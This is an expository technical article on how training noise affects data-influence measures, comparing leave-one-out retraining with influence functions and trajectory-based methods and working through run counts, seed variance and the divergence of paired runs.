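# Noise in data-influence measures: leave-one-out influence and trajectory-based influence compared

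## What it means for a training example to influence a model

A data-influence measure is a number that describes how much one training example changed what a trained model does. The idea comes from statistics, where people wanted to find single observations that shift a fitted line. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) illustrates it with points scattered along the line y = 2x, plus one stray point at x = 5, y = 1.2. The least-squares line through all the points is almost perpendicular to the line fitted without the stray one. Researchers now study the same idea in neural networks, mostly under the names data attribution and data valuation.

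A neural network trained twice on the same examples comes out different each time, unlike a line fitted twice to the same points. The difference is often larger than the presence of any one example would account for. Leave-one-out influence, the most direct measure, removes an example and trains again, so its scores tend to vary when the measurement is repeated. Trajectory-based measures follow the example through the recorded steps of a single training run. Their scores often repeat better, though they measure something slightly different.

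### Training, and where chance comes in

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. For any example, a loss function gives a number for how badly the model's output misses the desired one, so a smaller loss is better. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, showing how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased. Gradient descent takes a small group of examples (a batch), computes the gradient of their loss, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

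$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla \ell(z, \theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights after $t$ updates, $B_t$ is the batch, $\ell(z,\theta)$ is the loss on example $z$, and $\nabla \ell$ is its gradient. The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the length of the step. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples, and large language models are often trained for only one. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, and a training run is one execution of the procedure from starting weights to final ones.

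Training a model is partly random. The software draws the starting weights at random and shuffles the examples into batches. For image models, it often also crops or mirrors each picture at random, which practitioners call data augmentation. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, but it does not control variation from the hardware. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding in the last digits. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that users of one common software library could only turn this effect off, which reduced their speed by roughly 15%. Training noise is the variation in a model's output between runs on the same data with different seeds.

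### Leave-one-out influence

Take a training set $D$ and one example $z$ in it, and pick a test example whose prediction is of interest. Train one model on all of $D$ and another on $D$ without $z$. The leave-one-out (LOO) influence of $z$ is the test loss after retraining without it, minus the test loss with it:

$$\mathrm{LOO}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \ell(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_{D \setminus z}) - \ell(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_D)$$

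If the test loss is 0.40 with training example $z$ and 0.43 without it, the LOO influence of $z$ is +0.03, and $z$ helped. A negative score means the model does better on this test example without $z$. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) defines plain LOO with the subtraction reversed, so anyone comparing scores across papers has to check the sign.

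Marginal influence is the change that results from adding an example to, or removing it from, any given set of training data, not just the full set. Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, treat LOO as the special case in which that set is as large as possible. They note that this case is awkward because one more example changes a model's performance very little once the model has plenty of data.

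Scoring every example this way takes one training run per example plus one for the full set, or 55,001 runs for a standard collection of 55,000 handwritten digits. The formula also assumes that the data alone determine the trained model, but each of its two terms depends on the seed as well. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, therefore treat LOO influence as a random variable with a mean and a spread, and any single measured score as one draw from it.

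### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took from robust statistics a shortcut that needs no retraining. Think of the trained weights as a point of balance. At a minimum of the average training loss, the gradients of all $n$ examples cancel. Take one example away and the balance fails by $1/n$ of that example's gradient, so the weights slide until they settle again. Koh and Liang approximate the loss near the trained weights by a quadratic, for which a single step finds the new resting place, and then convert the slide into a change in test loss. With the sign convention above, the estimate is

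$$\mathrm{LOO}(z, z_{\text{test}}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla \ell(z_{\text{test}}, \theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z, \theta)$$

The rightmost factor is the pull of the training example on the weights, which is strong when the model fits the example badly and close to zero when it fits well. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Its inverse turns the pull into a movement: the weights barely shift where the other examples hold them in a steep valley, and travel far where the valley floor is flat. The leftmost factor gives the sensitivity of the test loss to that movement. (Koh and Liang print the product with a minus sign and without the $1/n$, because their quantity describes giving the example slightly more weight instead of removing it.)

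The Hessian is the part of the formula that takes the most computation, but leaving it out can make the estimates wrong. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell 1s from 7s, then dropped $H^{-1}$ from the formula. Every training image of a 7 now appeared to help with a test image of a 7, when many of them actually did harm. They also tested the full formula on a logistic regression for all ten digits. They removed the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence one at a time, retraining after each removal, and the estimates closely matched the measured changes.

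Logistic regression suits the method because the derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has converged to it. A neural network's loss has many minima, and where a run ends depends on where it started. Training usually stops before reaching any minimum. In some directions the loss may not curve upward, and then $H$ has no usable inverse. Practitioners work around this by adding a constant to the diagonal of $H$, which is called damping.

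*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the gap between influence functions and LOO retraining into five parts. Two of them, the linear approximation and the inexact solution for $H^{-1}$, are calculation errors, and for most networks they were at least ten times smaller than the rest. Most of the gap came from starting at the trained weights instead of new random ones, from damping (which amounts to a penalty on moving away from the trained weights), and from stopping training early. Influence functions therefore estimate quite accurately how an existing network would change if we removed the example but kept the network's predictions close to what they were, while LOO retraining describes a network trained from scratch without the example.

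In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) still list the same violated assumptions. They add that researchers increasingly question leave-one-out influence as a target, partly because it is so sensitive to the randomness of retraining.

### Three questions under one name

Suppose a network classifies a handwritten 7 as a 1, and the training set contains a 7 mislabeled as a 1. People who ask whether the bad label caused the error can mean different things, and the literature has often conflated them.

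The developers may want to know whether future networks, trained with new seeds and without the bad image, would do better on average. Expected influence, which is the LOO difference averaged over training runs, addresses this question. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, describe the dataset as determining a probability distribution over possible models, from which each run draws one. They also show that the average can miss changes in the spread between runs. In a small regression problem, removing one point moved the mean prediction only modestly but sharply widened that spread.

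The question may instead be about one particular trained network. What would the same training run, with the same starting weights and batch order, have produced without the image? *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calls this single-model attribution and holds everything except the data fixed, so that any difference in the output comes from the data. Trajectory-based measures such as TracIn and trajectory-specific leave-one-out address this question by tracing an example through the updates of one recorded run.

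The third possibility concerns whether the same image would do harm in somebody else's collection of digits. In *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020) imagine a seller who calculates an example's value within the seller's own dataset and charges a high price for it. The example may not be worth as much in the buyer's dataset, even if that dataset comes from a similar source. Their distributional Shapley value addresses this by averaging the gain in performance from adding the example to random samples of data of varying size.

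In classical statistics the first two questions have the same answer, because every run ends at the same minimum. In neural networks the answers can differ. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two identical copies of an example that enter training at different times. The influence function gives both copies the same score because it depends only on the final weights, but the early copy and the late copy can have had different effects in the actual run. Ilyas and Engstrom note that repeating the single-run calculation over many seeds gives the average effect. The effect in any one run can't be recovered from that average. Retraining a single pair of networks, one with the example and one without, gives only one noisy estimate of the average effect. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) takes a general rule from this literature, that one should decide which quantity is the target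 before judging how well a method approximates it.

### Signal, noise and splits

The signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the average effect divided by the standard deviation of its measurement. If removing an example raises the test loss by 0.03 on average, and single measurements have a standard deviation of 0.3, the ratio is 0.1. If the noise is normally distributed, a single measurement has the wrong sign about 46% of the time.

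A signal-to-noise ratio is hard to interpret without knowing what varied. Nguyen and colleagues count variation between training runs as noise, while Kwon and Zou count variation between draws of the other training data. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, invert the ratio and use variances. They trained models on many random subsets of a dataset and divided the variance due to the seed by the variance due to the choice of subset. The result was 3.43 for a small image classifier, 0.19 for a language-understanding task and 0.39 for a small language model. In the image classifier, the seed mattered more than swapping a large part of the training data, which is a far bigger change than removing one example. The problem is at least as severe in online reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own trial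 and error. *RL-IF* (2026) describes the signal-to-noise ratio of single examples there as "extremely low", and its evaluation adds a test on random subsets of 4,096 examples.

"Split" also has two meanings. It can refer to the choice of examples used to train the model or the choice used to test it. A new training split produces a different model, but a new evaluation split can change influence scores even though the model stays the same. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports a case in which only the evaluation prompts changed, 2,000 at a time. The gap in influence scores between differently labeled groups ranged from −1.04 to 0.20 standard deviations, so even its direction depended on the sample of prompts. The usual practice of randomly dividing one pool of data into training and test sets changes both splits at once, so either could explain a change in the scores. Below,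 "split" without a qualifier refers to the choice of training examples.

### Why it matters whether a score repeats

Someone refused a loan by an automated system may want to know which past cases influenced the decision. Nguyen and colleagues mention that a person could use such information to contest a decision by showing that the training data behind it are of poor quality. If retraining the model with a new seed leads to different cases being identified, the complaint loses its basis, unless it concerns only the particular model that made the decision and the measure describes that model.

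Developers who delete a harmful example will normally train the model again, and the new run will have its own noise, so they need to find an example that does harm in most runs. *f-INE* (2025) points out that when scores are inconsistent, nobody can be sure that removing the "influential" examples will change the model predictably. Similarly, an attacker who plants poisoned examples in a public dataset does not know which seed the victim will use and so, as Hammoudeh and Lowd observe, has to make them influential on average. Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting influence scores only for pairs of training and test examples whose effect is well above the noise, though such pairs were rare in their experiments.

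## The statistics of measuring one example's effect by retraining

Averaging over more runs would make more of the effects that Nguyen and colleagues studied distinguishable from noise, and the number of runs needed follows from elementary statistics. For a single example in a large dataset, that number is usually far more than anyone could practically run.

### Where the variation comes from

Call the training example $i$, which keeps $z$ free for its usual statistical meaning, a number of standard errors. Let $S$ be the other training examples and $\xi$ the seed. Vary and colleagues write a model's output as $F(S) + \varepsilon(S,\xi)$. Here $F(S)$ is the average output over all seeds, and $\varepsilon$ is training noise, which averages zero for any $S$. An observed effect $d_i$, the output without example $i$ minus the output with it, comes apart in a similar way:

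$$d_i(S,\xi) = \mu_i + \big[\mu_i(S) - \mu_i\big] + e_i(S,\xi)$$

The term $\mu_i(S)$ is the expected influence of example $i$ when $S$ is the rest of the training data, and $\mu_i$ is the average of this over samples of the other data. The last term, $e_i$, is the training noise in the difference between the two runs. It averages zero for every $S$, so it is uncorrelated with the bracket and the variances simply add:

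$$\mathrm{Var}(d_i) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_S\big(\mu_i(S)\big)}_{\text{between samples}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{Var}(e_i \mid S)\big]}_{\text{between runs}}$$

Developers who will retrain on the same dataset $S$ can ignore variation from the choice of $S$ and average only over training noise. Estimating an example's average effect across datasets of a certain kind requires averaging over both.

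More pairs of runs on the same sample reduce only the contribution of between-run variance. With $M$ samples of the other data and $R$ pairs of runs on each, the variance of the overall mean is the between-sample variance divided by $M$, plus the between-run variance divided by $MR$. Suppose both variances equal 1 and we can do 100 pairs of runs. Ten pairs on each of ten samples give a variance of 0.11, while one pair on each of a hundred samples gives 0.02. Using one pair per sample therefore estimates the mean more precisely, but we can't separate the two variances without at least two pairs on the same sample.

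Such repeats make the separation simple. Vary and colleagues, who apply it to outputs rather than effects, estimate the training noise by computing the variance across seeds within each sample and averaging the results. They then take the variance of the sample means and subtract the noise variance divided by $R$, which is how much training noise still contributes to the variance of the means.

They need this correction because their target is a correlation between predicted and retrained outputs, and noise biases a correlation towards zero however many samples there are. Without the correction, a fixed number of runs has to be split between adding samples and adding seeds per sample. Their error bound then falls at best with the cube root of the total number of runs, so halving it takes eight times as many runs. With the correction, two seeds per sample are enough, and the bound falls with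 the square root, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports an experiment that trained computer-using agents on every combination of three separate draws of training data and eight seeds. The choice of data accounted for roughly 16–22% of the variance on two tasks that training repaired reliably, and for 48% on the hardest. The effect that a seed had consistently across draws accounted for at most 10%, and most of the remainder was specific to one combination of seed and data. The data shares are rough because three draws are too few to estimate a variance precisely. The small seed share suggests that two runs with the same seed have little in common, at least when the data differ this much.

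### How many runs one effect takes

Now fix the dataset, and train $R$ models with example $i$ and $R$ without it. Each output has standard deviation $s$ across seeds. The runs come in pairs, one from each arm, which may share a seed, so their outputs have some correlation $r$. The variance of a single difference is $s^2 + s^2 - 2rs^2$, and averaging over $R$ independent pairs divides it by $R$:

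$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d_i) = \frac{2s^2(1-r)}{R}$$

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. A true effect of size $t$ stands $z$ standard errors from zero when $t = z\,s\sqrt{2(1-r)/R}$. Solving for the number of runs gives

$$R = \frac{2(1-r)\,z^2 s^2}{t^2}$$

The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs. The table applies the formula to invented but plausible values of $s = 0.1$ for the noise in the test loss and $z = 2$ for the threshold.

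| Removed | Effect $t$ | Correlation $r$ | Runs in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 example | 0.001 | 0 | 80,000 |
| 1 example | 0.001 | 0.99 | 800 |
| 100 examples whose effects add | 0.1 | 0 | 8 |

These run counts are low, because when the true effect is exactly two standard errors from zero, the measured effect falls below two standard errors half the time. Detecting the effect 80% of the time would take about 161,000 runs per arm instead of 80,000. The formula also assumes that removing the example doesn't change the spread of outputs, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues showed that it can. If the two arms have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the numerator $2s^2(1-r)$ becomes $s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2rs_1s_2$.

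Another measure of the problem is how well anyone could tell the two arms apart from a single run. *f-INE* defines influence similarly, as how easily the distribution of results with the example can be distinguished from the distribution without it. If both distributions are normal with $s = 0.1$ and their means differ by 0.001, the best possible guess about which one a run came from is right 50.2% of the time.

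Pairing is the remedy that takes the least compute, if it works. *LoRIF* (2026), which introduces a fast influence estimator for language models, includes a paired experiment with GPT-2 small. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained one model on 1,024 text sequences and 50 more that each lacked one sequence, for 2,550 runs in all. Within a seed, every run had the same starting weights and the same batches, except that the batch with the missing sequence shrank from eight sequences to seven so that later batches didn't shift. The researchers also turned off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training, and made the software deterministic. These controls are meant to raise $r$. How much they raise it depends on how quickly two nearly identical runs diverge, and 0.99 is optimistic for neural networks.

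It is easy to leave training noise out of error bars by accident. A common way to get a confidence interval is the bootstrap, which recomputes a result many times on random resamples of the test items. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that this holds the trained models fixed, so the interval reflects how the result would vary with other test items but not with another training run. The paper adds a separate term for seed variance. For configurations with only one run, it uses the variance from configurations with several, assuming that both are equally noisy. The same approach would help with influence, because estimating $s$ separately for every example would take too many retraining runs. The intervals in *LoRIF* also leave out retraining noise, because they come from resampling test passages after averaging over seeds.

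The opposite mistake is to count the same runs too many times. Nguyen and colleagues had 50 models with an example and 50 without, and compared every model in one set with every model in the other. Their formula for the standard error divides the variance of these differences by 2,500, the number of pairings. If the two sets are independent, the correct divisor is 50, because reusing models in more pairings adds no independent data. The printed standard error is then about seven times too small. However, some of their models shared starting weights across the two sets, and the formula leaves out any correlation this may have produced, which would have the opposite effect. Their p-values are better as a rough guide to which pairs are noisier than as exact probabilities.

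### Removing examples in groups

The last row of the table needs so few runs because a hundred equal effects add up to one a hundred times as large, which cuts the required runs by a factor of 10,000. With only eight runs per arm, an analyst would also have to estimate $s$ from those runs, which raises the threshold slightly above two standard errors.

The calculation assumes that the effects all have the same sign. If the 100 examples are chosen at random, and some help while others harm, their effects partly cancel. The total then typically grows with the square root of the group's size. In the illustration it would be about 0.01, and each arm would need 800 runs instead of 8. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that a group of related examples often has more influence than the sum of its members' separate influences. One likely reason is that a model trained without one of ten near-copies can still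 learn from the other nine.

*LoRIF* removed groups from a training set of 232,585 text blocks and retrained with three seeds. For each of ten test passages, it removed the 128 blocks with the highest estimated influence. Perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text, rose by 0.87 on average. Removing the 128 blocks chosen by a rival estimator raised it by 0.90, and the experiment could not distinguish the two. Removing the top quarter of the data raised perplexity by 13.1, which is 15 times the effect for about 450 times as many blocks. A smaller effect per block is expected when the most influential blocks are removed first. Part of the increase came from shorter training, since the number of epochs stayed the same and a smaller dataset means fewer updates.

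Removing a group of examples gives a stronger signal than removing one, but it doesn't measure any single example's effect. A measured effect of 0.1 for a hundred examples is equally compatible with a hundred effects of 0.001 and with one example producing the whole effect.

### The cost of scoring a whole training set

According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, estimating one example's LOO influence with a standard error of $\sigma$ requires training at least on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ models, and estimating it for all $n$ examples requires on the order of $n/\sigma^2$. The sample-size formula also scales as $1/\sigma^2$, with the constant factor $2s^2$. For a standard error of 0.0005, $1/\sigma^2$ is four million, and multiplying by $2s^2 = 0.02$ gives the 80,000 runs per arm. For the full standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, 80,000 runs without each digit and 80,000 on the whole set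 come to about 4.8 billion.

The factor $n$ arises because each run without example $i$ provides information about example $i$ alone. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, remove this factor by using every run to score every example. They train each model on a random subset of the data. To score an example, they compare the average result of the models trained with it to the average of those trained without it. They then regroup the same models to score the next example. This requires on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ models in total for the whole dataset.

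If each subset holds 70% of the data, as Feldman and Zhang recommend, the variance of one score is the variance of a single output divided by $0.21K$, where $K$ is the number of models. With the illustrative noise of 0.1, about 190,000 training runs would reduce the standard error to 0.0005 for all 60,000 digits at once. Removing the digits one by one would take more than 20,000 times as many runs. However, the scores measure an example's average effect in random subsets smaller than the full training set, rather than its effect in the full set, and the variation between those subsets adds to the noise in each score.

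Hammoudeh and Lowd recount that Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models on a collection of handwritten digits and another 4,000 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With 4,000 models, the standard error is about 3.5% of the spread of a single output, which is below 0.02 when the output is either right or wrong. That is precise enough for Feldman and Zhang's main interest, the effect of an example on the model's accuracy on that same example. This effect is close to 1 for a photograph that the network labels correctly only when it has trained on it, but an effect of 0.001 would be too small to detect.

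### Why ranking is harder than detection

Most uses of influence scores involve ranking examples. A developer may want the hundred most harmful examples, or an auditor may want the ten that best explain a prediction. Ranking effects usually requires more precise estimates than distinguishing one effect from zero, because the gaps between effects are usually smaller than the effects themselves.

Suppose two examples have true effects of 0.0010 and 0.0009. If both scores subtract the same full-data runs, those runs cancel in the comparison, leaving the difference between the models trained without one example and the models trained without the other. The earlier formula applies, with the gap of 0.0001 in place of $t$. The gap is a tenth of the larger effect, so ranking the two examples correctly takes 100 times as many runs as detecting the larger effect, or eight million per arm when $r =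 0$. A dataset of 60,000 examples contains about 1.8 billion pairs, and many of them will have far smaller gaps.

When many examples are scored, some will score high by chance. If none of the 60,000 examples had any effect, about 2,700 would still score more than two standard errors from zero, and the highest score would typically be more than four standard errors above zero. A threshold that is sensible for one example chosen in advance is therefore far too lenient for an example chosen because it scored highest among thousands.

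For the same reason, the top scores in a noisy ranking are exaggerated. Each measured score is a true effect plus an error, and examples with positive errors are more likely to reach the top. Suppose that the true effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.001, and that 22 pairs of runs per example, with $r = 0.99$, give a standard error of 0.003. Only a tenth of the variance among the measured scores then reflects real differences. The highest-scoring 1% of examples will have an average score of about 0.0084 but an average true effect of about 0.0008. Scores measured again with new seeds would have a correlation of 0.1 with the first set.

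Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The standard protection is to choose the top examples with one set of runs and measure their effects with another. The second measurement avoids the bias because the noise that put an example on the list doesn't carry over to new runs. This method doesn't recover examples that noise in the first set of runs kept off the list.

Comparing rankings from separate sets of runs shows whether there are enough runs. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) rejects single pairs of runs because their signal-to-noise ratio is too low, and uses 400 language models, each trained on a random subset of the data. The researchers divided these into separate sets of 6 to 192 models and ranked the examples with each set. Agreement between the rankings was levelling off near 1 with 96 models per set. These scores measure an example's effect on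 the model's handling of that same example, which tends to be much larger than its effect on anything else, so 96 models would not be enough to measure most effects of one example on another.

Noise in the measured effects also lowers the scores of good estimators. If a method predicts the expected outputs perfectly, its correlation with the outputs of actual retrained models, averaged over $R$ runs per subset, is only $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, where $\lambda$ is Vary and colleagues' ratio of seed variance to subset variance. That ratio is 3.43 for their small image classifier, so averaging over the usual five runs per subset would limit a perfect method to a correlation of 0.77. A score of 0.6 in such a test is therefore out of a possible 0.77 rather than 1.

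### What happens as the dataset grows

All of this takes the size of the effect as given, but an example matters less the more company it has. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, measured how fast its effect shrinks. They drew many random training sets of a given size $k$, trained a model on each with and without a particular example, and averaged the change in test loss. Then they repeated this for ten sizes between 100 and 1,000. The average effect followed a power law:

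$$\text{average effect of example } i \approx \frac{c_i}{k^{\alpha_i}}$$

For three kinds of model on three datasets, the law accounted for 93–99% of the variance in average effects across examples and dataset sizes. The exponent $\alpha_i$ varied across examples but was most often between 1 and 1.5. With ten times as much data, a typical example therefore has between a tenth and a thirtieth of its former effect.

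Theory gives similar exponents. Adding one example to a training set of $k$ shifts the fitted weights by an amount proportional to $1/k$, as in the influence function. The loss on a single test example generally has a nonzero slope in the direction of that shift, so the effect on it also falls as $1/k$. The average loss over the whole population is nearly flat around a well-fitted model, and its slope shrinks as the data grow, so the effect on it falls faster, as $1/k^{1.5}$ for a typical dataset. In linear regression, Covert and colleagues found that the leading term of the average effect falls as $1/k^2$, and that an example helps if its squared error is less than twice the average squared error. They stress that these results need strong assumptions and do not predict the exponents of real models.

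The signal-to-noise ratio depends on how fast the noise shrinks as well. Covert and colleagues fitted a second power law to the variance of the measured effects, which falls roughly as $1/k^{\beta}$. For logistic regression, $\beta$ was mostly between 2 and 4. For small neural networks and support vector machines (classifiers whose boundary depends on a few critical examples) it was mostly between 1 and 2. The noise itself is the square root of the variance, so

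$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} \propto k^{\beta/2 - \alpha}$$

In the neural networks, the exponent $\beta/2 - \alpha$ then lies between 0 and −1. In the middle of the two ranges, with $\alpha = 1.25$ and $\beta = 1.5$, it is −0.5. With that exponent, ten times the data cuts the ratio by a factor of about three and multiplies the runs needed for one example by ten. There are also ten times as many examples to score, and each run takes about ten times as long, so removing every example in turn takes about a thousand times as much compute. In logistic regression, the noise shrinks so quickly that the ratio can even improve with more data.

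The noise in these experiments comes partly from the changing samples of other data. When LOO influence is measured on one fixed dataset, the only noise is from training. If that noise stayed constant while the effect fell as $1/k$, ten times the data would require 100 times as many runs. With an exponent of 1.5, it would require 1,000 times as many. Kwon and Zou likewise found that effects are hardest to measure in the largest training sets. This problem is much smaller when a fixed share of the data is removed, because the removed group grows with the dataset. With an exponent of 1, that growth cancels the decline in each example's effect.

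It is uncertain how far these rates apply to large models. Covert and colleagues trained two-layer neural networks on features that a larger network had already extracted. Beyond about 2,500 examples, the measured effects shrank faster than their fitted curves predicted. If that pattern continues, extrapolating from small datasets will make measuring one example's effect look easier than it is.

Because the exponents differ, the ranking of examples changes with the size of the dataset even without noise. In the logistic regressions, examples far from the boundary between two classes lost their value fastest, while those close to it kept more. Covert and colleagues tested the effect of this on CIFAR-10 by choosing 20 images to add to a training set. When added to a set of 100, images chosen for their predicted value at that size improved accuracy by 3.3 percentage points on average, compared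 with 2.0 for random images. When added to a set of 1,000, images chosen for their predicted value at 100 improved accuracy by 0.05 points, barely more than random images, while those chosen for their predicted value at 1,000 improved it by 0.17. A developer who measures influence in a small dataset because the signal is stronger there may get a reliable ranking that is wrong for the full dataset.

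## Evidence on run-to-run variation, and why fixing the seed does not remove it

Pairing runs by seed saves many runs only if the correlation $r$ between their outputs is close to 1. A shared seed does not guarantee this, because random effects cancel in the difference only while the two runs stay similar. Networks trained from scratch for many epochs often diverge until they differ about as much as networks with unrelated seeds.

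### One source of randomness is enough

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with three separate seeds, one for the starting weights, one for the order of the training images, and one for the random changes to each image. Repeated runs with all three seeds fixed gave identical networks. Jordan then varied one source of randomness at a time.

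In short runs, each source contributed only part of the variation. After one epoch, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 1.33 percentage points when all three sources varied and clearly lower when only one did. In runs of 32 epochs or more, varying any one source produced roughly the full amount. Over 4,000 runs of 64 epochs, the standard deviation was 0.158 points when only the starting weights varied and 0.160 when everything did, a difference that could be due to chance. If the three sources had made equal and separate contributions, varying only the starting weights would have given about 0.092.

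These figures are small because they describe accuracy over 10,000 test images, where errors on different images largely average out. Single predictions vary far more between runs. In 60,000 runs, 36% of the networks classified one test image correctly. Influence scores usually concern single predictions, so this larger variation affects them.

Jordan also tested how small a change could make two runs differ. He trained pairs of networks with the same three seeds, but multiplied one randomly chosen weight in one network by 1.001 at the start of training. After 128 epochs the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images on average, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. Changing only the first batch of data had a similar effect. The networks disagreed less the later in training Jordan changed the weight.

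The two disagreement rates suggest that pairing would help very little here. If we write a prediction as a one for the chosen class and zeros for the others, the disagreement rate is proportional to the average squared difference between two networks' outputs. That average is $2s^2(1-r)$ for paired runs and $2s^2$ for unrelated ones, so $1-r$ is about 5.14/5.19, or 0.99, and $r$ is about 0.01. In the earlier illustration, pairing would therefore reduce the number of runs per arm only from 80,000 to about 79,000.

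### A change in the last digit

Jordan was replicating *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, in which Summers and Dinneen made an even smaller change. They moved one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the computer could represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one such pair of runs, the two networks' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first epoch, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third. Both finished at about 90%. Across 100 networks that differed only by such a change, the average pair still disagreed on 10.6% of test images, compared with 10.7% when every source of randomness varied. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the figures were 20.6% and 20.7%.

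Rounding differences in the graphics processor alone can make runs diverge. When Summers and Dinneen fixed everything else and let only the rounding vary, pairs of networks classified 10.5% of images differently. Pairing runs therefore requires making the hardware deterministic as well. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*, did this for a heart-rhythm classifier, and repeated runs on the same hardware produced identical weights. However, that guarantee covers only runs on identical data, and a leave-one-out comparison changes the data by design.

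### How a small difference grows

*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) analyzes two runs that have the same seed but whose training sets differ in one example. The weights are identical until that example comes up. The two runs then make different updates, which leave them with slightly different weights. After that, they mostly compute gradients on the same examples, but the gradients differ because the weights do.

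What happens to the gap depends on how the loss curves. Suppose that the gap at step $t$ is $\delta_t$ and lies along a direction in which the batch loss has constant curvature $h$. The two gradients then differ by $h\delta_t$, and after a step with learning rate $\eta$ the gap is

$$\delta_{t+1} = (1-\eta h)\,\delta_t$$

Where the loss curves upward, as in a bowl, $h$ is positive. With a moderate learning rate, the factor $1-\eta h$ is between 0 and 1, so the gap shrinks. On a ridge, where the loss curves downward, $h$ is negative and the gap grows. If $\eta h$ is −0.01, the gap grows by 1% per step and is about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 steps. A gap can also grow in a bowl if the learning rate is so high that each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther from it than it started.

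A convex loss has no ridges, so if the learning rate is low enough, steps on shared examples never widen the gap between two runs whose data differ in one example. Only steps on the differing example can widen it. If the loss also curves upward by at least some amount $\gamma$ in every direction, steps on shared examples bring the runs closer together. Hardt and colleagues prove that the expected difference in loss on any example is then at most $2L^2/(\gamma n)$ however long training lasts, where $L$ is the largest possible gradient length and $n$ is the number of training examples. Such a loss has a single minimum, so runs on the same data end in the same place whatever the seed, and replacing one example moves that place only slightly.

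Experiments with linear models are consistent with this. When Summers and Dinneen made their one-bit change in a linear classifier, no test predictions changed. Adding one hidden layer brought the instability back, with a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.28 points.

In a non-convex problem, two runs can also end up on opposite sides of a ridge and descend into different valleys. The final difference then depends little on the size of the original disturbance. *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima* (2017) proves that this can happen even in simple non-convex problems. For any dataset size, it constructs two datasets that differ in one example, and a range of starting points from which gradient descent on the full dataset reaches a different result for each. The gap between the results doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. This is a worst case.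 In the same setting, stochastic gradient descent, which uses one example at a time, is stable because its first step seldom uses the example that differs.

Real networks also diverge more slowly than the worst case allows. Hardt and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same seed on datasets that differed in one example. The distance between the two networks' weights grew less than proportionally with the number of steps, although the theory allowed exponential growth. The distance grew faster when they put the differing example at the very start of training.

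### When a run is most sensitive

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how this sensitivity changes over a run. They trained a network to a chosen point, copied it, disturbed the copy once, and finished training both with identical batches and deterministic hardware. They then measured how far the loss rose along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. A large rise, or high barrier, means the two networks settled in different valleys of the loss landscape.

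At the start of training, changing a single weight reliably produced a barrier. By 0.5% of the way through, the same disturbances had much less effect, and after half the run only very large ones, about a tenth of the scale of the starting weights, still produced a barrier. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, also found an early sensitive period. In one image classifier, a disturbance of size $10^{-7}$ led to a large barrier only if applied within roughly the first 2,500 updates. In another, the cutoff fell between updates 100 and 500.

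The timing matters for leave-one-out influence because removing an example doesn't change the run until the point where that example would first have appeared. In a 64-epoch run, every example appears within the first 1.6% of training. In a single-epoch run, as is common for large language models, only one example in 200 appears in the first 0.5%. Pairing may therefore work better for most examples in such runs, but neither experiment tested language models trained from scratch.

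Runs that end in the same valley may still not make the same predictions. Kwok and colleagues found that networks with no barrier between them still differed in their internal representations. Summers and Dinneen, who measured the spread in accuracy instead of barriers, found that sensitivity declined only gradually. When they kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then let the randomness differ, the final variation was nearly as large as if the runs had differed from the start. Their disturbance continued until the end of training, while Kwok and colleagues applied theirs once. Removing an example falls between the two, since it changes one batch in every epoch.

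### Removing an example compared with drawing a new seed

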